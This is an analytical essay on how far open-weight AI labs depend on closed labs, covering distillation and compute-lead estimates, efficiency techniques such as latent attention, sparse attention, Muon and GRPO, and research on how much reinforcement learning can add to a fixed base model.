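Labs that follow can learn a lot just from knowing that something is possible. Once OpenAI had shown with o1 that training a model to reason at length worked, other labs could put people and compute into the idea at much less risk. Several produced reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, although the o1 figure is a guess. Ho also repeats a rumour that Anthropic had reasoning working about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. If true, this suggests that rich labs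 act on such news at least as quickly as poor ones.

A capable team may need little detail about a model to build a similar one. In 2021, a small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. They knew the outline of its design but not the exact architecture or training methods. Their model, RoseTTAFold, scored about 80% on an accuracy measure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and Ho estimates that it used roughly half the training compute.

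The leader's example can also determine what a follower works on. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites an unnamed source who said that, without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars. The company had been looking for something important to do and had considered nuclear fusion and air taxis. This is only one person's account of what would have happened, but it illustrates a benefit that can't be measured in tokens or chips.

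Methods also pass directly from one lab to another. Toner, who runs a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told the Senate that a valuable training secret may be a single sentence. Researchers often take such secrets with them when they change jobs. Other secrets are stolen. In 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging and took details of how it develops its technology, and in April 2026 attackers stole four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American labs. Neither case shows that the theft helped an open lab train a better model. Closed labs also learn from open ones through publication, hiring and gossip, which reduces open labs' net benefit from these channels.

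The price of training material falls with time. Reinforcement learning requires environments, which are sets of tasks with the software a model needs to attempt them and a way to score the result. ChinaTalk reports that frontier labs pay a premium for the newest environments and datasets, and that vendors often sell them more widely and far more cheaply months later. If a lab waited and paid a tenth of the original price, for example, it could spend the savings on something else. In a long slowdown, this discount would eventually disappear unless vendors found other customers willing to pay the premium for new material.

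### How many months the head start is worth

Ho asks whether these advantages can make up for having a tenth of the compute, which is roughly what many Chinese and open labs have. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

Ho thinks that copying closed labs' methods falls far short of offsetting a tenfold disadvantage. Even a lab that fully understood a new closed model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving in that time. In practice, the lab would also have to find out which details matter, and MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. Ho also draws a rough comparison from economics, where a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. That is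 a real benefit, but it doesn't suggest that copying could make up for so large a disadvantage.

Distillation helps more because the leader has no stronger model to copy. Ho guesses that it shrinks the tenfold gap severalfold without closing it, and doubts that poorer labs make up the rest by inventing more than rich ones. If distillation cut the gap by a factor of four, for example, a 2.5-fold gap would remain.

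The best-known estimate converts compute into months. As ChinaTalk relays it, IFP gives the top American labs about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Going by how capability has risen with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP then uses evidence such as DeepSeek's experiment to estimate that distillation recovers about 6.5 of them. 80,000 Hours describes the effect as equivalent to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Together these figures fit a rule in which every doubling of the compute advantage adds the same amount to the lead:

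lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(compute advantage)

A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, or 13 months. A fourfold increase in Chinese compute would remove two of those doublings and leave 6.5 months.

That remainder almost exactly matches the gap that 80,000 Hours reports between the two countries' models. But the calculation assumes that only distillation helps Chinese labs catch up. If copied methods and cheaper data also help, then either distillation closes less than 6.5 months of the gap or the compute advantage should produce a lead of more than 13 months. ChinaTalk takes the second view and expects the total benefit of following to be somewhat larger than 6.5 months.

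IFP's August report describes a tenfold compute advantage and an eight-month American lead, and it cites an industry estimate that countering distillation could add about seven months. That implies a lead of about 15 months without distillation, whereas the rule above gives less than 11 for a tenfold advantage. The two estimates of distillation's value are close, but they rest on inconsistent assumptions.

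Other estimates also suggest that distillation roughly halves the gap. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, quoted in Hindustan Times, thinks a Chinese lag of three to six months could almost double without it. Anthropic has argued that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, but only by stopping both distillation and the evasion of chip controls, so its range can't be used to estimate the effect of distillation alone. These figures compare countries, so they apply to open labs only to the extent that open labs and Chinese labs overlap, which they now largely do.

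### What imitation leaves out

Several experts think distillation gets too much credit for Chinese labs' progress. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post on beren.io, says that a frontier model's outputs are excellent for getting a new model started on reasoning but are not the main driver of that progress. Toner similarly told the Senate that distillation was unlikely to be the sole or even the primary reason Chinese developers follow so closely.

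Their case is strongest on reinforcement learning. A model can learn what success looks like by imitating good solutions, but it gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. Lambert, whom Ho cites on this point, argues that strong reasoning across many environments normally requires large-scale trial and error by the model itself. An open lab therefore still has to build the environments and pay for the training. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* adds that a teacher model's outputs can interact unpredictably with what the student model has already learned and don't always improve the student. Using a closed model to grade the student's attempts would avoid part of this problem, but the student would still have to make them.

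Open models have also beaten closed ones at particular tasks. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) disputes a White House memorandum's claim that distilled models never reproduce the full performance of the original, citing Zhipu's GLM-5.1 in cybersecurity. Another example is Kimi K3, which ranked first in web design. Pure imitation would rarely produce such wins, which show that the open labs added something of their own, even if it was only more training.

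ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred the company's AI division from distilling anyone else's models. According to AI Under Heaven, he wanted to avoid angering the White House, and he thought that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would make it difficult to get ahead.

Closed labs have begun making distillation harder, which tests how much it matters. Anthropic says its new measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects some distillers to get around them. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index, now scores 47 to Claude Fable 5.2's 65, and gives an estimate that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months. A growing lag could mean the measures are working, but nobody can yet separate their effect from that of US restrictions on Chinese access to rented chips, imposed at about the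 same time, or of changes to Artificial Analysis's tests.

### What would stop with the leader

An estimate in months measures how much distillation narrows open models' lag, not how much faster it makes them improve. On the IFP figures, a lab that lost access to closed models would eventually settle 13 months behind the leader instead of 6.5, but could then still improve as fast as the leader.

If the leader stopped, copying would do little to help an open lab surpass the leader's last model. If the lab's own research continued at its old pace, the lab would reach the old frontier in about six and a half months if it could build on everything it had already copied, or in about 13 months if its own training had to cover the whole distance.

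Even the longer figure could be too optimistic, because open labs' past pace depended partly on closed labs showing which ideas were worth pursuing, and nobody has measured how many months that saved. But open labs would keep the models and skills they already have, and they can distil from one another. The evidence suggests that a meaningful part of open progress would stop if the leading closed labs stopped, but it doesn't establish whether that part is closer to a tenth or a half.

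## Techniques first published with open-weight models

Open labs also develop their own methods, and they publish far more about them than closed labs do about theirs. Most of these methods make a model of a given ability cheaper to train or run. The reasoning recipe DeepSeek published with R1 improved ability much more, but OpenAI already had a reasoning model by then.

### Latent attention and smaller experts

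For each new token, a language model uses a mechanism called attention to draw on all the tokens before it. Each earlier token has a key, a list of numbers that determines how relevant it is, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. The model stores keys and values in memory, in the key-value cache, to avoid recomputing them. This cache grows with every token, and in long texts it limits how many answers a chip can produce at once.

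DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention with DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024 and kept it for V3. As the company explains in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model stores a short summary of each token and rebuilds the keys and values from that:

summary = W₁ × token

keys = W₂ × summary

values = W₃ × summary

The model learns the three W matrices during training. It stores only the summary and a small extra key for the token's position. For example, if a layer makes 128 comparisons in parallel, each with 128 numbers for the key and 128 for the value, an ordinary cache stores 32,768 numbers per token. A 512-number summary and a 64-number position key take up 576, about 57 times fewer. The saving is smaller compared with models that already share keys and values between the parallel comparisons, a technique from 2019. DeepSeek found that the compressed version performed about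 as well as ordinary attention.

V3 also refines the mixture-of-experts design, which Google had used years earlier in systems such as GShard. DeepSeek splits the experts into many smaller ones, so the router can pick a more precise combination, and adds shared experts that process every token.

Routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts. The other experts then learn little, and the chips that hold them sit idle. Earlier designs discouraged this by adding a penalty to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gives each expert a bias, which the router adds to the expert's score when choosing experts. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises the bias of underused ones. The bias does not affect the weight given to a chosen expert's output. DeepSeek reports better performance with this method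 than with penalties alone, though V3 keeps one very small penalty.

Several later open models use an even smaller share of their parameters for each token, based on the sizes given in *K2-Horizon* (2026), which compares recent open and closed models, and in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's own report.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
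| GLM-5.3 | 743 billion | 40 billion | 5.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 2.9% |

These shares overstate the saving, because a model that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would probably be better than V3.

DeepSeek also did much of V3's training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which use less memory than the usual 16-bit ones. It says nobody had previously shown that this works for such a large model. DeepSeek used all of these methods in the same training run, so the low total of 2.8 million GPU-hours, which excludes earlier experiments, doesn't show how much each one saved.

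### Attending to fewer tokens

Latent attention makes each token cheaper to store but doesn't reduce the number of comparisons. Because every token looks back at all the others, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek describes a way round this called sparse attention. A small component, the lightning indexer, first gives every earlier token s a rough relevance score for the current token t:

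score(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ · ReLU(qⱼ · kₛ)

Here kₛ is a short key for the earlier token, each qⱼ is a short query from the current token, and wⱼ is the weight given to that query. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The main attention then uses only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, which is about a sixtieth of the tokens at the end of a 128,000-token document. The indexer still scores all of them, but it is so small that this takes relatively little computation.

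DeepSeek added sparse attention to a model it had already trained. It first froze everything except the indexer, which it trained for 1,000 steps to predict which tokens full attention weighted most heavily. It then switched to sparse attention and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens, about 6% of the number used to pretrain V3. The resulting model was cheaper to run on long texts and scored about the same as its predecessor on standard benchmarks and in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers they prefer. It scored four points higher on an independent test of long documents.

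V4 goes further by merging the stored entries of neighbouring tokens. Some layers then choose among the merged entries, while others merge many more tokens at a time and attend to all the results. DeepSeek estimates that with a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as V3.2 and 10% as much cache, even though it has more active parameters. The smaller V4-Flash needs 10% as many operations and 7% as much cache as V3.2. The savings are largest for very long texts, which matter most for agents that work for hours and models that reason at length.

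V4 also changes how information passes between layers. Normally each layer adds its output to a running signal. V4 refines hyper-connections, a design by Zhu and colleagues that widens this signal into several parallel streams and mixes them at every layer using a learned matrix. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers. If mixing strengthened the signal by 10% at each of 60 layers, for example, the signal would end up about 300 times too strong. DeepSeek therefore requires the matrix to have no negative entries and every row and column to sum to 1, which prevents mixing from amplifying the signal. This lets a lab widen the signal with little overhead.

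Because these designs are public, outsiders can combine them. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) combines DeepSeek's indexer with a method from Qiu and colleagues that Alibaba uses in Qwen3-Next. That method adds learned gates that can suppress parts of the attention output. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, the gates cut the share of attention going to a text's first token from 47% to under 5% and made training more stable.

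### Muon

An optimiser is the algorithm that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. For nearly a decade, almost every lab used Adam or its variant AdamW, which both set the size of the change separately for each weight. Jordan and colleagues published an alternative, Muon, in 2024. Moonshot adapted it for large language models, first training a 16-billion-parameter model and later using a Muon-based optimiser for Kimi K2.

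Muon treats a whole matrix of weights as one object. It averages the recent corrections to the matrix, which usually push hard in a few directions and weakly in many others, and then makes the strengths of all these directions roughly equal. Doing this exactly would be slow, so Muon repeatedly applies a short formula that changes the strength σ of every direction at once. *Muon* (2025), a test of the optimiser on models with latent attention and mixture-of-experts layers, uses five rounds of

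σ → 3.4445σ − 4.7750σ³ + 2.0315σ⁵

A direction with a strength of 0.1 rises to 0.34 after one round and 0.99 after two, while one that starts at 1 falls to 0.70 and then rises to 1.11. Later rounds keep both roughly between 0.7 and 1.1. Muon then rescales the update to the size AdamW would have used, so a lab can keep most of its existing settings.

Estimates of the saving differ widely. According to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), Moonshot's researchers found Muon about twice as efficient as Adam in pretraining. *Muon* supports this, reporting that the optimiser reached the same error as AdamW with 48 to 52% as many operations. But *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that Muon needed only 10 to 15% fewer tokens. The teams used different models and batch sizes, and a badly tuned older optimiser can easily make a new one look good, so the smaller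 figure deserves some weight. Muon's extra computation is unlikely to cancel the gain. *Dion* (2025) cites a theoretical overhead of 0.5% for a training run the size of Llama 3.1-405B's, although existing software repeats some of the work, which increases the overhead.

A twofold saving on all of a lab's compute would be worth 3.25 months under the Institute for Progress's rule for converting compute into months, and a saving of 10 to 15% would be worth about half to three-quarters of a month. Muon must contribute less than this, because the measured savings apply only to pretraining, which uses part of a lab's compute. Muon also shortens the lag only if the leader doesn't use it too.

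Muon, which independent researchers published in 2024, spread quickly among open labs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models whose developers adopted it. By mid-2026, three competing companies had adopted the method, and none of them had to discover it alone.

### How DeepSeek trained a model to reason

DeepSeek's R1 is the strongest evidence that open labs can be a source of new methods. The most informative part of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a preliminary model, R1-Zero. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model, without first training it on worked solutions. The model had to write out its reasoning and then its answer in a fixed format. A program rewarded it for a correct final answer and for following the format, but did not score the quality of the reasoning.

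The training algorithm was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers had published in February 2024. It simplifies PPO, an algorithm that OpenAI researchers published in 2017. PPO usually trains a second model, about as large as the first, to predict from an unfinished answer how good the final result will be. This takes a lot of memory, and the predictions are difficult when a model may revise its reasoning several times. GRPO does without the second model. It generates a group of G answers to the same question, gives each answer i a reward rᵢ, and compares the rewards:

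Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Aᵢ is the answer's advantage. Training then adjusts the weights to increase

J = (1/G) Σᵢ min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD

The ratio ρᵢ measures how much more likely the updated model is to give answer i than the model that produced it. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio far beyond 1 in a single update, and ε sets the limit. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps.

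Suppose the model answers a question 16 times and gets it right four times, earning a reward of 1 for each correct answer. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from them. The training questions therefore have to be hard enough that the model sometimes fails, but not so hard that it always does.

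DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, using 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question. The model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised accuracy to 86.7%. The model's answers grew much longer during training, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of this.

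R1-Zero's output often mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. To make R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable solutions and added further rounds of reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, so R1-Zero had already achieved nearly all of the gain in mathematics. R1-Zero did better on the GPQA science questions, scoring 75.8% to R1's 71.5%. The later stages helped more with following instructions and programming contests.

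GRPO itself was less important than the experiment as a whole. When DeepSeek compared it with PPO on a smaller model, PPO did much worse with its usual settings but came close after careful tuning. GRPO mainly saves memory and tuning effort. The improvement came from rewarding correct answers on a large scale and depended on a base model that could already solve some of the problems.

### Disclosure and invention

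OpenAI had the first strong reasoning model, o1, but didn't publish the method behind it, so DeepSeek was the first to disclose a full recipe for such a model. DeepSeek already had a suitable algorithm, GRPO, before o1, but that doesn't show that it would have put so much effort into long reasoning without OpenAI's example.

R1-Zero wasn't completely independent of OpenAI's models either. DeepSeek trained its base model, V3, on ordinary web pages and e-books, but found that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI models. DeepSeek says it didn't add them deliberately and accepts that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. Nobody has published a measurement of how much this helped.

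Outsiders usually can't tell who first developed the other techniques. The publication date of latent attention shows when everyone else could start using it, but OpenAI or Google might have had something similar a year earlier, or might never have thought of it. Closed labs have probably adopted some open techniques. Epoch AI notes that they follow the academic literature, and a company that spends billions on compute has a strong reason to test an optimiser that might halve its pretraining costs. But this is an inference from their incentives and their access to the research. Outsiders can trace Muon from Moonshot to Zhipu and DeepSeek because those companies publish technical reports, and there is no comparable public record of what goes into Claude or GPT.

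If a closed lab secretly developed a technique before an open-weight developer published it, that affects who deserves credit more than whether open-weight developers could replace closed labs. If DeepSeek developed latent attention independently, it can do original research, even if a closed lab had already developed the same technique in secret. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 is weaker evidence of this ability because OpenAI had already shown that reasoning models were possible.

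A detailed report can also save other labs many failed experiments. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them can send the same token to different experts. Training then changes parameters that had little to do with the answer. To prevent this, DeepSeek records which experts the model used to generate the answer and uses the same ones in training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that this was crucial for keeping reinforcement learning stable. A lab that had to discover such a fix alone could lose months, even though the fix doesn't create a new ability.

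### Scarcity against experiments

Open labs may plausibly be better at finding efficient methods because they have fewer chips. A small lab has to save compute to compete, while a rich one can often solve a problem by spending more. Ho adds that a failed gamble costs more when the training run is many times larger, which may encourage frontier labs to keep using proven methods. Ho cites latent attention and GRPO as signs of excellent research taste at DeepSeek.

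But Ho doubts that poorer labs innovate faster overall. Researchers need compute to test whether ideas that work on small models also work on large ones, and AI labs spend most of their compute on such experiments. Richer labs can also attract more of the best people. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the gap is still roughly twofold after adjusting for purchasing power. Some inventions also save proportionally more compute in larger training runs, so labs that can afford the largest runs benefit most.

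The historical record supports Ho, though it is short. Modern language models based on the Transformer architecture, scaling laws (which predict how performance improves with compute), and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. But the Transformer dates from 2017 and scaling laws from 2020, before DeepSeek or Moonshot existed, so only the reasoning-model example compares today's open labs with closed ones. Anthropic's lead in agents, which SemiAnalysis describes, would be another example. Ho also concedes that the inventors may not have needed much compute to come up with these ideas. Rich labs had many of the best researchers as well as the most chips, and there are too few cases to separate the effects of the two.

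DeepSeek's diagnosis fits Ho's view fairly well. In December 2025, it wrote in *DeepSeek-V3.2* that the gap between open and closed models appeared to be widening. It attributed this to inefficient attention, too little post-training compute, and agents that handled unfamiliar tasks badly. Sparse attention was a clever answer to the first problem. Addressing the others took money and computing power as well as ingenuity. DeepSeek raised its post-training budget to more than 10% of the pretraining cost and built over 1,800 environments for agents to practise in.

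Ho's remaining objection is that a published method helps everyone. If it halves the compute both sides need to train a given model, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute still has a tenth. This is a good reason not to expect efficiency research to close the gap while both sides are developing at full speed, but it has much less force in a slowdown. If the leader is not allowed to train a larger model, it can't use the savings to extend its lead, while an open lab can use them to train a better model on the chips it has.

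### Cheaper models and better ones

Latent attention, fine-grained experts, sparse attention and Muon all mainly reduce the computing resources needed to reach a given level of capability. But a lab with a fixed number of chips can use the savings to build a more capable model. V4 comes closest to having raised the frontier this way. DeepSeek says more efficient attention lets it routinely offer a million tokens of context, and that V4-Pro beats Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic long-context tests. However, the company places V4-Pro three to six months behind the best closed models on reasoning.

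The method behind R1 improved ability much more directly, raising the AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%. It advanced the frontier for everyone who had not already discovered such a method, but the overall frontier did not move because o1 had already reached that level.

Even together, these methods have not brought open models level with closed ones on difficult new tasks. *K2-Horizon* includes a test in which models look for known errors in mathematical papers. GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% of them, while GLM-5.3, the best open model, found 51.5%. Six open models combined found 526 distinct errors, fewer than the 555 Astra found alone.

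If the closed labs stopped at a fixed level, savings like these could still take open labs past it by a known route, with larger models, longer contexts and more reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's record makes this quite plausible. There is much less reason to expect an open lab to find an entirely new route, as OpenAI did with o1, because the two most recent routes both began in closed labs.

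## How much post-training can add to an open base model

An open lab that wanted to pass a stalled frontier could train a larger model or apply more reinforcement learning to an existing one. If cost, a chip shortage or the law ruled out the larger model, and nobody released another big open base, anyone with enough chips could still continue training Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3. The companies that built these models would have an advantage because they know their own training methods and already have practice tasks. Product companies, universities and perhaps AI agents could also do some of the work.

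Post-training can add a lot to a base model. Reinforcement learning alone raised R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME problems fivefold, and *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) puts the compute for that training at 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. It is much less clear how many times anyone could get a gain like this from the same base model.

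### Compute-equivalent gain

A ten-point rise on a maths test is hard to compare with a ten-point rise on a test of general knowledge. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore expressed improvements as the extra training compute that would have had the same effect. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score thanks to some enhancement, and an ordinary model would need compute C′ to reach that score, then

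compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Toolformer is a model of about six billion parameters that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, maths and dates, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train (about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, compared with 1.5 × 10²²). On those tests, the fine-tuning therefore helped at least as much as a roughly 20-fold increase in training compute would have, yet it used only about 0.1% as much compute as pretraining. The tools made no significant difference to translation.

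The figure of 20 is probably too high. The definition assumes that the ordinary model uses its compute efficiently, but OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which researchers now consider far too few for its 175 billion parameters. A better-trained model could have matched GPT-3 with less compute.

Most of the enhancements in the survey were worth more than five times as much training compute on the tasks they suited, and fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% of pretraining. Davidson and colleagues concluded that far more organisations could extend a frontier model than could build one. But they relied on other people's published results and did not establish how much a developer would gain by combining several enhancements. They also saw signs that some gains shrink as models improve. Prompting Google's PaLM to reason step by step was worth about nine times as much compute on some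 maths tests, but the technique helped newer models less on other tests.

This kind of ratio doesn't show whether an enhancement gave the model a new ability or uncovered one it already had. Much of the reinforcement learning research since 2025 has been about that distinction.

### Solving a problem once in 256 attempts

If reinforcement learning creates abilities, a frozen base could keep improving for as long as somebody supplied new tasks. If it only helps the model use what it learned in pretraining, the base sets a limit. Researchers have tried to settle the matter with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that the model gets right with probability p each time,

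pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Evaluators don't know p, so they generate n answers, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. They then work out how likely a random selection of k answers is to include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time. After training, it solves the first 80% of the time and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 40%, but its average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

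*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern across several model families and kinds of task. In one experiment, the researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 hard maths problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Reinforcement learning | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
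| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

As training went on, the model solved more problems at the first attempt but fewer within 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues also tested published models with up to 32 billion parameters. In maths, programming and image-based problems, the base models overtook their trained versions once both were allowed tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

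With so many attempts, a model could reach some right answers by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the base model's rarest successes on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one correct answer had valid reasoning. Programming tests, which guesses rarely pass, showed the same pattern.

"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce. Distillation seemed to add new reasoning ability. A Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested. But distillation requires a stronger teacher, which the best open models would lack if closed models were unavailable.

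### Longer training and better tasks

One objection is that pass@k gives base models credit for right answers with wrong reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as successful only if the answer and the reasoning are both correct. DAPO-Qwen-32B, a model trained with reinforcement learning, beat its base model on this measure at every k up to 1,024. The result conflicts with Yue and colleagues' manual check, which covered only a small number of solutions.

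Another objection is that the early experiments were too short. In the ProRL project, Nvidia researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours. They reported that it found solution strategies beyond those of the starting model.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested that claim with thousands of attempts per question on most benchmarks. Four of its authors had worked on ProRL. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but no longer solved 175 that the starting model had solved. Only nine of the 48 were in maths. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL raised first-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On a few other puzzles, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested.

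One of these, BoxNet, also showed the clearest gain in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), in which Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on maths alone. Pass@1 on BoxNet rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and pass@1,024 rose from 34% to 51%. On most maths tests, however, pass@1 rose and pass@1,024 fell. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change on one programming benchmark, so results from one mixture of tasks may not apply to another.

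Part of this dispute is about what counts as a new ability. Wu and colleagues point out that a language model gives every possible answer at least a tiny probability. If training raises a model's chance of solving a problem from one in 10,000 to one in 100, its chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts rises from 10% to almost 100%. On a benchmark, that looks like a new ability, even if the model could already use the same strategy before training. It is also a new ability in practice, because nobody would make 10,000 attempts to get one success.

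Even with a much lower bar, new abilities are rare. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published models with the reasoning models their developers had started from. Yang divided each change in score into three parts:

- finishing, or answering before the permitted tokens run out
- reliability, or being right once the answer is finished
- reach, or solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the reverse

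With tight token limits, 82% of the change came from models finishing their answers. When the starting model already had enough tokens, most of the gain came from more reliably solving problems it could already solve. Solving problems beyond the starting model's ability never added more than 2.1 percentage points. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and only 3.5% of those solutions held up.

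Research on small models has found similar results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports 29 GSM8K problems that a model solved only after training, but the untrained model solved all 29 when allowed up to 64 attempts. The paper also found that longer training can modestly improve reasoning.

A model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, so more attempts help on the hardest problems. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 has a 1.6% chance of containing a success and a group of 512 has a 40% chance. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes BroRL, a method that uses larger groups for this reason. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) instead gives the model guidance from a teacher on problems near or beyond its limit. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 on Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models,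 but some of the new knowledge presumably came from the teacher.

Developers can also train a model to combine skills. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. After training, their models solved larger puzzles and used arrangements of operations that had not appeared in training. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined maths problems in pairs so that solving the second required the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs scored 69% on chains of three problems, compared with 40% after ordinary training.

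*OMEGA* (2025) found much less transfer than *Composition-RL*. Training on two maths skills separately improved each one but often did not help with problems that needed both. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that required a new strategy. The difference may be that *Composition-RL*'s model had practised combining problems. If so, open labs could get more from a frozen base by building combined problems, but they would have to know which combinations to build.

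The evidence favours the view of Yue and colleagues that training usually sharpens what a model can already do, but it also supports their critics' claim that training can add new abilities. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that training mostly sharpens existing abilities and may unlock new behaviour close to the limit of what the model can do.

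This still leaves a lot of room for improvement. Yue and colleagues tried six training algorithms on their maths problems, and each trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Closing that gap would be a large gain, even without any new ability. Reliability also matters more in long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time, with no chance to correct mistakes, will complete a 50-step task about 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed about 61% of the time.

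### Curves that level off

Khatri and colleagues measured how quickly these returns diminish, in experiments at Meta that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the share of problems solved, R, to the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed to get half the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, roughly the value in one set of fits for the paper's own recipe, a lab gets 80% of the gain at twice C_mid, 94% at four times and 99% at ten times. After that, more training of the same kind adds almost nothing to the score.

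The curve fitted to results from the recipe, ScaleRL, levelled off at 61% on maths problems the model had not trained on. ScaleRL's largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours on an 8-billion-parameter model, and a curve fitted to the first half of that run closely predicted the second half.

Developers can raise the ceiling. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Larger batches, longer reasoning and a larger model also raised it. A version of Meta's Llama 4 Scout passed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. A lab with a fixed base model can't switch to a larger one. But Kimi K3 has hundreds of times as many parameters as the model in the main experiments, so those experiments don't show where its performance would level off.

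The formula also assumes a fixed set of training problems. New kinds of tasks can start a new curve, so the supply of good tasks may matter more than the ceiling on any one set.

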